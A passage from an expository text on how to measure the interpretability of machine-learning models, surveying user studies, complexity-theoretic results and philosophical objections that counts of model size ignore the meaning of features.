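The type of algorithm is a reasonable rough guide to start with. Once the hospital has trained the models, it can measure them directly and no longer has a reason to rely on type alone. The guide also has to be right about which types people find easier to understand, and the usual charts rest on their authors' judgement.

### Asking users to rate the types

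Herm and colleagues tested the usual order on medical students, whom they recruited online as future users of diagnostic systems. They trained five types of model on each of two datasets: 303 patients with 13 features each, for detecting heart disease, and 3,762 brain scans, for detecting tumours. After discarding careless responses, they had 100 participants for the heart data and 101 for the brain scans.

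Participants saw pictures that explained specific predictions using only what each type of model offers by itself. They rated how good each explanation was from 1 to 7, without knowing how accurate the models were.

| Type of model | Median rating (heart) | Accuracy (heart) | Median rating (brain) | Accuracy (brain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4 | 63% | 3 | 44% |
| Decision tree | 6 | 74% | 4 | 58% |
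| Support vector machine | 3.5 | 82% | 3 | 66% |
| Random forest | 5 | 78% | 4 | 66% |
| Deep neural network | 2 | 84% | 2 | 89% |

Herm and colleagues found three groups rather than a smooth curve. The decision tree and the random forest had the highest ratings, linear regression and the support vector machine were in the middle, and the neural network came last. Participants rated linear regression about the same as the support vector machine, although the usual chart ranks linear regression first.

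The high rating for random forests is probably misleading, because each forest had 100 trees and Herm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show participants all of them. The accuracy figures also need some caution, because about 55% of the brain scans showed no tumour. A model that always answered "no tumour" would therefore have been more accurate than linear regression, which was right only 44% of the time.

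Ratings for the same type of algorithm also changed with the data. The median rating for decision trees fell from 6 on the heart data to 4 on the brain scans, although the trees had a depth of five or six in both cases. Different people rated the two datasets, but Herm and colleagues had reason to expect low ratings for the brain-scan tree because it tests individual pixels, which mean little to a reader, rather than medical features like those in the heart data.

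In a second experiment, 98 participants rated different explanations of the same neural network for brain scans. The median rating was 2 with no explanation, 3 when they saw which areas of the image were relevant to the model in general, and 6 when they saw either which areas were relevant to the particular prediction or similar scans with the network's predictions for them. Ratings of this one network ranged as widely as ratings of all five types of algorithm on the heart data. The ratings therefore depend partly on how a model is presented, which a chart of algorithm types leaves out.

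An earlier study by the same group, *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* (Wanner, Herm and colleagues, 2021), used four datasets and also found that the trade-off between accuracy and explainability was less gradual than the charts suggest and depended on the situation. Both studies measured people's opinions of the explanations. Herm and colleagues note that they did not measure whether participants understood the models or performed better with them.

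### Ranking types by theorem

Some computer scientists have tried to replace opinions about which types of model are interpretable with proofs. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) work out how hard it is for a computer to answer the questions someone might ask about a prediction. They assume that every feature and prediction is a yes or a no.

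We can try their questions on the bank's points system from earlier. It gives two points for more than three late payments, one for high debts and one for low income, and predicts default at two or more points. Suppose an applicant has all three problems.

- What is the smallest change that would reverse the prediction? The applicant has to get below two points, which takes two changes, such as fewer late payments and lower debts.
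- What is the smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction? The late payments are enough, since they already bring two points. Barceló and colleagues call such a set a minimum sufficient reason.
- If we fix only some of the features, how many of the possible cases lead to default? With high debts fixed, there are four combinations of the other two features, and three of them lead to default.

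Anyone can check all eight combinations of three yes-or-no features, but 50 features have more than 10¹⁵ combinations, so a computer needs a faster method than checking each one. Barceló and colleagues call one type of model more interpretable than another with respect to a question if the question belongs to an easier complexity class for the first type. The easiest class here is polynomial time, in which the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Problems that are complete for Σ₂ᵖ or #P are thought to be harder still.

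| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of cases | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

These results mostly support the common belief that neural networks are harder to interpret than trees and linear models, but they don't show which of the other two is more interpretable. Counting cases is easy in a tree because each leaf covers a known share of the combinations, so the computer only has to add up the shares of the leaves that predict default. Counting is harder in a linear model, which has no leaves to add up. But finding a smallest sufficient reason is easy in a linear model, because the computer can fix the features that support the prediction most strongly, one by one, until the rest can't overturn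 it. In a tree, the fixed features have to rule out every path to the opposite prediction, and it is hard to find the smallest set that does so.

The order also depends on whether one is explaining a single prediction or the whole model. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) define a global sufficient reason as a set of features that determines the prediction for every possible input. The smallest such set contains exactly the features that can change the prediction, so its size is the number of features used, which Molnar and colleagues estimate by sampling.

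For trees, finding the smallest global reason takes polynomial time, but finding the smallest reason for a single prediction is NP-complete. For linear models, the single-prediction problem is easy and the global one is hard. Suppose the bank adds half a point for applicants who have recently moved. The new feature has a non-zero weight, but the other points always add up to a whole number, so the extra half can never raise a total from below two to the threshold of two. We can see that the feature is irrelevant in this small model, but in a large one with arbitrary weights, a computer may have to search a huge number of totals to check whether any falls just short of the threshold.

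Bassan and colleagues find that the global question is easier than the local one for neural networks, as it is for trees. Later papers extend the approach. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) covers ensembles, *Additive Models Explained* (2025) covers models that add up separate effects, and *Hard to Explain* (2024) covers explanations for inputs that resemble the real data.

### Redundant paths in decision trees

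Decision trees do well on most of these scales because a reader can follow the path to a leaf and treat it as the reason for the prediction. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, object that the path often contains conditions the prediction doesn't depend on.

The bank's seven-node tree, for example, tests late payments first, then debts, then income. An applicant with few late payments, high debts and a low income follows a path with three conditions to a prediction of default. But the number of late payments doesn't matter here, because the tree would also have predicted default if there had been more. An applicant who reads the path could easily think their good payment record counted against them.

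A path can contain any number of redundant conditions. Suppose a tree tests for 20 warning signs in a row and predicts default as soon as it finds one. An applicant who has only the last sign gets a path with 20 conditions, although that sign alone guarantees the prediction. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite a general theorem from earlier work that some trees with m features have a path with m conditions, of which a single one is sufficient for the prediction.

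They also measured redundancy in models trained on real data. In trees of depth at most six or eight learned by one program, up to about 60% of the conditions in a path were unnecessary on average, depending on the dataset. The figure reached about 50% for ordered rule lists, where they counted the rule that applied and one failed condition from each relevant earlier rule. In a published tree for diagnosing heart disease, at least 10 of the 19 conditions on one path were redundant.

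Marques-Silva and Ignatiev call a model comprehensible only if a person can inspect it and find a sufficient reason with nothing superfluous in it. They conclude that trees and rule lists fail this test. The test is very strict, since a path with a redundant condition is still a correct explanation, and a reader can follow it without knowing that a shorter one exists. Their results give a better reason to doubt that path length measures how much a user needs to know. They also show how much trained models of one type can differ, since average redundancy was close to zero on some datasets and more than half on others.

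### From a type to one trained model

A complexity theorem describes how the work needed for the hardest cases of a model type grows with their size. When Barceló and colleagues prove that a question is NP-complete for neural networks, they show that no algorithm can answer it quickly for every neural network, assuming P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. This is a property of the model type and, unlike a position on a chart, doesn't depend on anyone's impression.

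It gives little information about a particular network. A network with three yes-or-no inputs has only eight cases, so someone could write all its predictions on a small card. Counting cases is #P-complete for linear models in general, but the difficulty comes from weights with many digits. If all the weights are small whole numbers, as in the bank's points system, a program can go through the features one at a time and count how many combinations reach each total. This is fast even with hundreds of features.

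Problems that are hard in theory can also be solved quickly in practice. Deciding whether any change to the input would alter a rule list's prediction is NP-complete, and computing a reason without redundant conditions is also hard for rule lists. But the program that Marques-Silva and Ignatiev used to check for redundancy took a small fraction of a second per case on a laptop.

A problem that is easy for a computer can be impossible for a reader. A program can quickly find the smallest change to an input that reverses the prediction of a decision tree with a million nodes, but nobody could find it by reading the tree. Barceló and colleagues present their results as a comparison between a formal concept of interpretability and common beliefs about a subjective one, and they do not claim that their concept is the right one. Their theorems show which questions software can always answer quickly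 for a given type of model, but we have to examine the particular tree a bank has trained to find out whether a person can understand it.

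## The objection that these measures ignore meaning

Even with one particular tree, a researcher who looks only at its size can misjudge how understandable it is. Freitas (2013) makes this objection in *Comprehensible classification models*, after comparing five types of model, including decision trees, rules and nearest-neighbour methods. He calls size "just a syntactical aspect" of a model and argues that people's understanding also depends on which attributes (features) the model uses.

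Researchers also had little evidence for their assumption that people find smaller models more comprehensible. The computer scientist Michael Pazzani remarked in 2000 that no study had shown this. This was only a gap in the evidence, but Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014) later cited several surveys in which simple measures of complexity corresponded poorly to the comprehensibility of classification trees.

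### Understanding a model and accepting it

Freitas supports his objection with cases from medicine. In one, taken from Lavrac (1999), doctors preferred larger decision trees to smaller ones. A size measure would have ranked the smaller trees higher.

Another example, which Freitas cites from Elomaa (1994), is a medical tree with only one question, whether the patient has a fever. Doctors would not accept such a tree. Elomaa's paper, *In Defense of C4.5*, was a reply to Robert Holte, who had found that 1R, a program that bases its predictions on a single feature, was almost as accurate as C4.5, which learns trees with many tests. *In Defense of C4.5* argued that the small difference in accuracy was still significant and pointed out several deficiencies of classifiers with limited complexity.

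The fever tree is as small as a tree can be while still testing something, so it gets the best possible score on any count of nodes or conditions. A doctor can see immediately what it predicts for every patient, and presumably rejects it because it ignores everything else that matters for a diagnosis. The example shows that people can understand a model without accepting it, but not that size is a bad measure of understanding.

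The preference for larger trees is harder to classify. A larger tree might help doctors understand how two illnesses differ, or it might seem more trustworthy only because it includes the tests they would do anyway. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the doctors to apply both trees to new patients, then compare the errors they made with each.

People can also accept a model that they have misunderstood. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, give an example with two rules about films:

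- If a film came out in 2006 and is in English, its rating is good (confidence 80%, support 10%).
- If a film came out in 2006 and John Smith directed it, its rating is good (confidence 90%, support 1%).

Confidence is how often a rule is right when it applies, and support here is the share of all films it applies to. In a collection of 1,000 films, the first rule would be correct for 80 of the 100 films it applies to, and the second for 9 of 10. The second figure could easily be luck. Psychologists have found that people, including colleagues who know statistics, pay too much attention to the percentage and too little to the sample size. A reader may therefore find the second rule more convincing because they have misjudged the evidence for it. Both rules have two conditions, so comparing their lengths would not reveal the mistake.

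Kliegr and colleagues apply results from psychology that they did not test on users of machine learning. They share Freitas's concern about meaning and propose to measure interpretability by plausibility, or how believable a rule seems. But they acknowledge that someone who finds a rule plausible may not have understood it correctly, and that the opposite is often true. They want a rule to seem as plausible to people as the data make it. That is a reasonable aim for software design, but a researcher who only asks people how plausible a rule seems is measuring acceptance rather than understanding.

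Freitas's cases are therefore weaker evidence about understanding than they first appear. But the objection doesn't depend on them, because we can also show that counts ignore meaning by changing what a model's features mean without changing its structure.

### Replacing the features

Suppose a bank uses a decision tree with three tests. The first checks whether the applicant's income is below 30,000. If so, the tree predicts default when debts exceed 10,000. If not, it predicts default only when debts exceed 40,000. This makes some sense, since people with higher incomes can usually repay larger debts.

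Suppose someone replaces income with the third digit of the application number and debts with the last digit. If the third digit is below 3, the new tree predicts default when the last digit exceeds 1. Otherwise, it predicts default when the last digit exceeds 4.

Both trees have seven nodes, four leaves and a depth of two. Each prediction takes two conditions, so both trees have eight conditions in total when written as rules. They also have the same description length if the code allows the same number of thresholds for each feature. The only difference is that the second tree gives no reason to expect anyone to default.

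We can state the argument more generally. Let r(m) be the model we get by replacing the features of m, and let s be any measure that counts parts. Then

s(r(m)) = s(m).

s has the same value for m and r(m). If a reader understands m better than r(m), no function of s can give the reader's level of understanding, because it would have to assign two values to the same number. Combining several counts doesn't help either, because the replacement leaves each of them unchanged.

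Measuring accuracy would usually expose the second tree, because the digits of an application number shouldn't predict default. But suppose the third digit identifies the branch that received the application and the last digit identifies the type of loan. The tree could then be quite accurate and still seem senseless to anyone who doesn't know how the bank numbers its applications. Once a colleague explains the numbering, the tree makes sense, although its nodes haven't changed.

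The argument is more damaging when the features have unexplained names such as V17 and V42, because the reader then can't apply the tree at all, even though the counts are the same. Anyone can apply the tree with the digits without error, so its flaw is a lack of justifiability, which Bibal and Frénay treat as separate from interpretability.

### Changing the vocabulary

It is also possible to make a model as small as we like by defining new features. Suppose the bank has a neural network f with millions of weights, which returns 1 for default and 0 for repaid. We can define a feature called "risk flag" as the network's own output:

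z(x) = f(x).

A tree that predicts default exactly when z(x) = 1 needs only one test, and it agrees with the network on every applicant. The same trick works for any classifier with two labels. A count of nodes therefore means nothing until we decide on a vocabulary, the set of features that a model may use.

In practice, a lender may refuse everyone whose credit score is below 600. That rule has one condition, but the score comes from another model, which the applicant usually can't see.

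An obvious repair is to count the feature definitions as part of the model, which would make the tree with the risk flag slightly larger than the network. But this would also penalise definitions that help readers. Body mass index is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres, and any doctor can read the condition "body mass index above 30". A tree that could test only weight and height would need many tests to approximate the same boundary, and the doctor would find it harder to follow.

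It is also unclear where to stop counting definitions. Even income has a definition, which determines whether it includes overtime or a partner's earnings. If we count no definitions, every classifier can be written as a single test, and if we count all of them, even the bank's original tree becomes long. It makes sense to stop at terms the reader already understands, but we can't identify those terms by counting.

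### Simplicity and language

Philosophers of science ran into the same problem when they tried to say what makes one theory simpler than another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* still presents the problem of how, "if at all", one can measure simplicity objectively.

Nelson Goodman objected to measuring a theory's simplicity by the number of its basic terms, because we can always combine several terms into one. For example, if a theory uses the terms "is a tenant" and "is in debt", we can replace both with a single relation R, which holds between x and y when x is a tenant and y is in debt. As long as there is at least one tenant and one person in debt, we can recover the original terms, because x is a tenant if R holds between x and somebody, and y is in debt if R holds between somebody and y. The theory now has one basic term instead of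 two but is no simpler. Goodman therefore looked for a measure that also depended on the logical structure of the terms, such as how many things they relate.

Goodman's best-known example shows that structure isn't enough either. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain time, or if it is blue and nobody does. "Bleen" is the same with the colours exchanged. "Grue" seems more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a time. But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before that time and bleen otherwise, which is just as complicated. Goodman preferred "green" because people have long used it to make successful predictions. This is a fact about speakers' history, and it doesn't follow from the form of the words.

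John Kemeny defended simplicity in 1953 by showing that if we order the possible hypotheses by simplicity and always choose the simplest one that fits the observations, we can expect to reach the true hypothesis eventually, provided it is in the list. But this defence assumes an order, which can change with the language used to state the hypotheses. It also doesn't address whether people can understand simple hypotheses.

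The theory of Kolmogorov complexity may seem to offer a way out. The Kolmogorov complexity K_U(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a computer U print a description of x. It depends on the computer's programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal computers U and V (ones that can run every possible program), there is a constant c such that

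|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The proof is short. To run a program written for U on V, we put an interpreter in front of it that translates U's language into V's. The interpreter has the same length whatever x is, so for objects that take billions of bits to describe, the difference is usually too small to matter.

But the models people hope to read are small. The bank's rule list with two rules took about 33 bits to encode, and an interpreter can easily take thousands. The theorem therefore allows the simpler of two such lists in one language to be the more complex one in another.

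We can even design a computer V to favour one model. If the first bit of a program is 1, V prints that model and stops, and if it is 0, V runs the rest of the program as U would. The favoured model then has a complexity of one bit, and every other model is one bit more complex than under U. The first bit has the same role as the risk flag in the tree, and the invariance theorem doesn't rule out V.

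### Size as a necessary condition

A defender of size measures can accept all this and make the weaker claim that a model has to be small for people to understand it, even though being small isn't enough. Replacing the features of a tree doesn't refute this, since a tree with a million nodes is unreadable whatever its features are called.

Räz (2024) gives the best support for this reply in *ML interpretability*, where he asks why simple models are interpretable. He focuses on what he calls functional interpretability, or how well a person grasps the function a trained model computes. He sets aside whether the function is true of the world. People can grasp a function by changing an input and observing the output, by looking at a graph, or by recognising the form of the formula.

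A reader can see from the form of a linear model that each feature contributes separately and that the same change in a feature always has the same effect. In the formula debts − income + 20, an extra 1,000 of debt raises the result by 1 for every applicant, so someone who knows how the formula behaves for one applicant knows how it behaves for all of them. With a tree, the reader has to see how it divides the applicants into groups, because they can't infer its prediction for one group from its prediction for another.

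As a result, size matters more for trees. Räz points out that a tree without a size limit can fit any finite dataset perfectly, and concludes that only small trees are interpretable. He treats this as a matter of degree, so he doesn't need to say exactly how small a tree must be.

These reasons hold just as well for features called V17 and V42. A reader can still see that a linear model responds to V17 in the same way everywhere. So one kind of understanding depends mostly on form, and counts can give some idea of it. Räz argues that we need this kind of understanding before we can ask why a model behaves as it does, but he doesn't think it is enough to understand the model fully. He considers it important partly because people have to know what a model predicts before they can challenge a decision. An applicant whose refusal depends on V17 would also need to know what V17 is.

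Räz's analysis also counts against using one number for size. He finds that interpretability depends on the number of inputs, the size of the model, how curved the effects of single features are, and how features interact. These factors can conflict. Small trees often contain interactions among several features, yet people can follow them because each interaction is a sequence of yes-or-no questions. Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), a method that combines ideas from linear models and trees, penalises both the number of variables and the number of splines when it selects a model. Räz notes that no theory determines how to balance the two.

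The claim that small size is necessary supports an upper limit on size, but researchers often use size for more than that. An algorithm that minimises the number of nodes treats every removal as an improvement, even in a tree that is already easy to read. If two medical trees are equally accurate, it will choose the fever tree over one with five tests. The doctors' preference for larger trees is evidence against this practice, at least if they were choosing between trees they could read, but it is not evidence against an upper limit.

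The limit also applies only within a given set of features. A decision tree that needs hundreds of tests on weight and height may need only one on body mass index. People can't easily read the version with hundreds of tests, but there may be another version they can read easily.

### Fixing the vocabulary in advance

Experts could prevent these tricks by choosing the vocabulary before anyone trains a model. A bank might allow income, debts, late payments and other terms its loan officers use every day, and exclude the risk flag. A count of conditions would then at least compare models written in terms the loan officers understand.

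This is a good answer to the argument from vocabulary, and it probably describes what many researchers assume when they count rules. But the number of rules is then informative only because of the experts' judgement about meaning, and someone who reports the number alone leaves that judgement out. The vocabulary may also suit only some readers. A loan officer may understand "debt service ratio" immediately, while an applicant may need the definition.

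Experts can't always provide such a vocabulary either. In the brain scans that Herm and colleagues used, the features were individual pixels. A doctor knows what a pixel is, but no choice of pixels would give the tree the terms doctors use to think about a scan, such as "swelling" or "tumour".

Even when their terms are clear, models of the same size can differ in how justifiable they are. If the bank's data include shoe size, everyone will understand a tree that predicts default from it, but hardly anyone will see why it should be right.

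### Leaving meaning to feature design

A further reply is that whoever designs the features is responsible for their meaning, and a measure of the model should deal only with what the model does with them. Räz draws a similar line. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton objected that linear models often need heavily processed features to be accurate, which can make them harder to interpret. Räz accepts that this is a real problem, but says it concerns understanding the world with the help of a model, not understanding the model itself.

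The distinction is useful because it helps us decide what to repair. If a short rule list is unreadable because of its feature names, the bank should explain the names and has no reason to shorten the list. But a size measure scores only the structure, and a loan officer reads the features and the structure together, so the bank can't determine from the score alone whether the officer will understand the result.

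Design and learning are also hard to separate. When a bank provides 200 candidate features, the learning algorithm chooses which of them appear in the tree. Two trees may be equally large and accurate, even if one uses income and debts and the other uses digits of the application number. Freitas wants a measure of comprehensibility to account for this choice of features, but a count of nodes can't distinguish the two trees.

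Meaning depends on how a model uses its features as well as on which ones it uses. Suppose we swap the predictions for applicants with low incomes, so that the bank's tree predicts default for those with small debts and repayment for those with large ones. The tree still uses the same clearly named features, and every count is unchanged, but a loan officer would immediately suspect a mistake. Researchers can rule out such reversals with monotonicity constraints, but they have to know something about lending to require that higher debts never lower the predicted risk.

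## What user studies show about size and understanding

When Pazzani remarked in 2000 that no study had shown smaller models to be more comprehensible, hardly anyone had tested this. Researchers have done so since 2011, and their results seem to conflict, but the experiments measured different outcomes. In some, people made more mistakes with larger models, while in others they preferred the larger ones. Someone may apply a model correctly but slowly, or find a rule convincing without understanding it, so it helps to consider each outcome separately.

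### Applying a model correctly

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes applying it to new cases. This definition lets researchers test comprehension without relying on anyone's opinion of the model.

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, gave 51 business students decision tables, trees and rules, none of which the students had used before. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the prediction for each. The students had to classify cases, check whether a model agreed with a statement, and decide whether two models were equivalent. According to the summary by Piltaver and colleagues in their survey plan, *Comprehensibility of Classification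 Trees*, the students gave fewer correct answers, took longer and felt less confident with larger models. They did best with decision tables, and found questions about a model's logic considerably harder than classifying a case.

This is fairly direct evidence for size measures. However, Fürnkranz and colleagues note that the relationship with size was weaker in parts of the study, and that Huysmans and colleagues did not report whether the students knew anything about the models' subject. Some of the difficulty with larger models may therefore have come from unfamiliar terms.

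*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) avoided this problem by using animals, which everyone knows something about. The dataset describes 101 animals by features such as whether they have feathers or lay eggs, and sorts them into seven classes such as mammals, birds and fish. The researchers used 11 main trees, varying the number of leaves from 3 to 11 and also varying the number of branches at each test. Of the 69 participants, 52 completed the whole survey: 26 students, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other IT specialists.

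| Task | Correct answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal from a table of its features | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Say which features would have to change to put it in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Find a property that is unusual for a class | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

The structure of the tree had only a limited effect on how many answers were correct. This doesn't contradict the results for the business students, because almost everyone could classify an animal with any of these trees. People got 97.6% of the answers right overall, so a larger tree would have to be much harder to use before the errors became noticeable. Piltaver and colleagues attribute the few mistakes in this task to random slips and warn against extending their results to large trees.

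The task and the reader made a more visible difference. Experts and students were about equally good at checking statements, but when asked which features would change the class, experts were right 96% of the time and students 83%. In the search for unusual properties, the figures were 89% and 64%. Studies that recruit only students could therefore give a biased picture of how well experienced users understand a model.

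Neither experiment compares trees with formulas or neural networks. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues compared all three by counting operations, the calculations and comparisons a person carries out to get a prediction. The bank's formula, debts − income + 20, takes three operations because the person subtracts, adds and compares the result with zero. The bank's seven-node tree also takes three operations, all comparisons, for an applicant with few late payments and high debts.

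In one study, 1,000 participants worked out the predictions of decision trees, logistic regressions (linear models that predict a probability) and neural networks, and how those predictions would change if the input changed. Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose, and participants did better with trees and logistic regressions than with neural networks. These results give some support to operation count as a measure of size that works across types of model. However, it treats subtracting one five-digit number from another and checking whether income exceeds 30,000 as equally hard.

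Predicting what a model will do is also different from using it well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues studied this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), which reports experiments with 3,800 participants. They used linear models that predict New York apartment prices from two or eight features. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its prediction. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at working out what it would predict.

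Participants who saw the model's weights didn't follow its predictions more closely than those who didn't see them. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A bank that wants its loan officers to catch bad predictions therefore can't assume that a short formula will help, even if the officers can calculate with it.

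### Response time

The size of a model matters less if the reader can ignore most of it. Piltaver and colleagues measured this with question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf someone has to reach to answer a question about a tree. In the bank's seven-node tree, question depth is one for an applicant with more than three late payments, because the first test settles the prediction. In the same tree, it is three for an applicant with few late payments and high debts.

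They compared questions that differed by one step in depth while the number of leaves and branches stayed the same or nearly the same. In the classification task, the deeper question took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and participants rated it as significantly harder in 16. More leaves also slowed people down, but only when the question wasn't trivial. If the answer was close to the top of the tree, the leaves further down made little difference.

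Question depth had a stronger effect than any other tree property the researchers varied. This supports Otero and Freitas's decision to count the conditions a model evaluates for each prediction instead of all the conditions in the model. The advantage of question depth was smaller when people had to check a statement or find an unusual property, because they had to read more of the tree. The auditor who reviews the bank's whole model and the clerk who explains single decisions may therefore need different measures.

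Wording can matter more than any of these counts. People took longer to check a negated statement than a positive one, rated it as harder, and made more mistakes. This effect was greater than that of a deeper question, more leaves or more branches. Piltaver and colleagues recommend avoiding negation in models where possible, but doing so doesn't lower the count of conditions, because "the animal has feathers" and "the animal does not have feathers" each count as one.

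In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues tested which kinds of complexity slow readers down. They wrote sets of rules about the food and medicines of fictional aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. They varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same terms appeared. Participants had to work out what the rules recommended, check a recommendation, or say whether a change in the input would change the recommendation.

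Longer rules and more new concepts increased response times and made participants less satisfied, while accuracy showed no clear trend. New concepts had the largest effect. This matters when people shorten a model by defining new features. If a bank wrote "overstretched" in its rules instead of listing high debts and a low income each time, the rules would be shorter, but a reader new to the word would have to learn it first. We can't tell from the experiment how much time a loan officer who already uses the word would save, because no participant had prior experience with the aliens.

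### How easy people say a model is

The strongest support for size measures comes from people's ratings of whole decision trees. Piltaver and colleagues asked participants to rate 11 trees from 1 (very easy to comprehend) to 5 (very difficult), and compared the average ratings with several counts. The correlation was 0.97 for the number of leaves, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. It was 0.88 for the number of nodes, 0.57 for depth and 0.17 for the number of branches at each test.

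A correlation of 0.97 is high, but it comes from only 11 trees about the same animals. Averaging the ratings also removes much of the disagreement between participants, so the number of leaves would predict one person's rating less well. On average, participants did not rate any tree as difficult. The results show that people notice the difference between 4 leaves and 10, but not how many leaves make a tree unreadable.

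Piltaver and colleagues also propose two measures of their own. For each leaf l, let d_l be its depth and w_l a weight that the user chooses. The first measure is

c₁ = Σ w_l d_l, over all leaves l.

The second replaces the depth of each leaf with the sum of the branching factors on the path to it:

c₂ = Σ w_l Σ b_i,

where b_i is the number of branches at test i, and the inner sum is over all tests on the path from the top to leaf l.

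The bank's tree has leaves at depths 1, 2, 3 and 3. If every weight is 1, c₁ is 9, the same as Margot and Luta's index for the tree, because the depth of a leaf is also the number of conditions in its rule. If each weight is the share of applicants who reach that leaf, c₁ is the average number of conditions per prediction, which is what Otero and Freitas measure. Every test in the bank's tree has two branches, so c₂ is twice c₁, or 18 when every weight is 1. c₁ and c₂ can rank trees differently only if some tests have more than two branches.

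With all weights equal to 1, c₁ had a correlation of 0.74 with the ratings and c₂ had a correlation of 0.90. Weighting c₂ by the share of animals at each leaf raised its correlation to 0.94, still slightly below that of the number of leaves alone.

Piltaver and colleagues consider the main advantage of these measures to be that they account for the tree's semantics as well as its structure. This is true in a limited sense, since a bank that cares most about defaults can give more weight to the leaves that predict default, so that trees with short paths to those leaves score better. But the weights apply to leaves, and neither formula includes the features. If we replace income and debts with digits of the application number and keep the weights, both measures stay the same.

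The same survey contains a small test of what such a replacement does to readers. Participants saw pairs of trees side by side and said which was more comprehensible, on a scale from −3 to 3. A positive average means that they preferred the first version listed here:

| Comparison | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Diagram instead of plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves instead of 10 | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names instead of meaningless ones | 1.54 |
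| Diagram with pie charts of the classes instead of one without colour coding | 1.1 |
| Shallower subtrees on the left instead of a random order | 0.56 |

The trees with meaningful and meaningless names had the same structure, so every count of their parts was equal. Participants still clearly preferred the meaningful names, almost as strongly as they preferred 4 leaves to 10. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing the objection from meaning directly. But it was a single question about people's opinions, and the study did not measure how many mistakes they would make with the meaningless names. Piltaver and colleagues also acknowledge that participants preferred the diagram style they had used throughout the survey.

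Averages can also hide disagreement. When participants compared a tree with three branches at each test to a deeper version with two, 42% saw little or no difference. The rest had definite preferences but were split about evenly between the two trees, so no single weight for branching would suit both groups.

In an earlier study, Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) found that larger models can seem easier to understand. They showed students pairs of models produced by six algorithms and asked which model in each pair was more understandable. Fürnkranz and colleagues report 100 students, while Piltaver and colleagues report 50. The students found larger models more understandable for a dataset about labour contracts, which they probably knew something about, but smaller ones more understandable for a dataset about prescribing contact lenses, which they probably didn't know about.

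Allahyari and Lavesson attribute the difference to prior knowledge. On a familiar subject, extra steps and attributes may help people follow a decision, while on an unfamiliar one they are just more to read. This is plausible, but two datasets can't establish it, because they differ in more than familiarity. The models also came from different algorithms, so a larger model could also differ in its features or form. In their survey plan, Piltaver and colleagues raise another possibility, that some of the simple trees seemed hard to comprehend because they conflicted with what the students knew.

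### How convincing people find a rule

Fürnkranz and colleagues asked people about plausibility instead. They call one model more plausible than another if a user is more likely to accept it. They recruited participants through CrowdFlower, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and showed them pairs of rules with the same prediction. The rules were about mushrooms, traffic deaths by country, the quality of living in cities, and film ratings. People know enough about these topics to understand the rules, but not enough to know which ones are true.

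In one pair, for example, one rule classified a mushroom as edible if it had broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, one ring and brown spores, while the other required only a particular smell. Participants chose the more plausible rule and said whether their preference was strong or weak. The rules in most pairs were about equally accurate and covered similar numbers of cases, so they differed mainly in their conditions.

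Their five experiments collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people, and the experiment on length accounts for 1,002 of those judgments. The last column of the table gives Kendall's τ, a measure of correlation that ranges from −1 to 1. Positive values mean that people found longer rules more plausible.

| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgments | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |
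| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Traffic deaths | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |

The first two correlations are statistically significant and the other two are not. People did not prefer shorter rules on any of the four subjects. But the strongest result comes from only 10 pairs, each judged 25 times. Repeated judgments improve the estimates for those pairs but provide little evidence of how people would judge other rules for mushrooms.

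People might prefer the longer rule partly because it gives a better picture of what it describes. Fürnkranz and colleagues use elephants as an example. "An animal with a trunk is an elephant" is enough to recognise one, but adding the large ears, tusks and grey skin tells us more about what elephants are like. Someone who wants to know what edible mushrooms are like may similarly be dissatisfied with a rule about smell.

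People may also misjudge the logic. In a well-known experiment, participants read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice. 85% judged "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" more probable than "bank teller". The longer description can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but it sounds more like Linda, so people treat it as more likely. Some may also read "and" as adding a second group of people, as in "he invited friends and colleagues".

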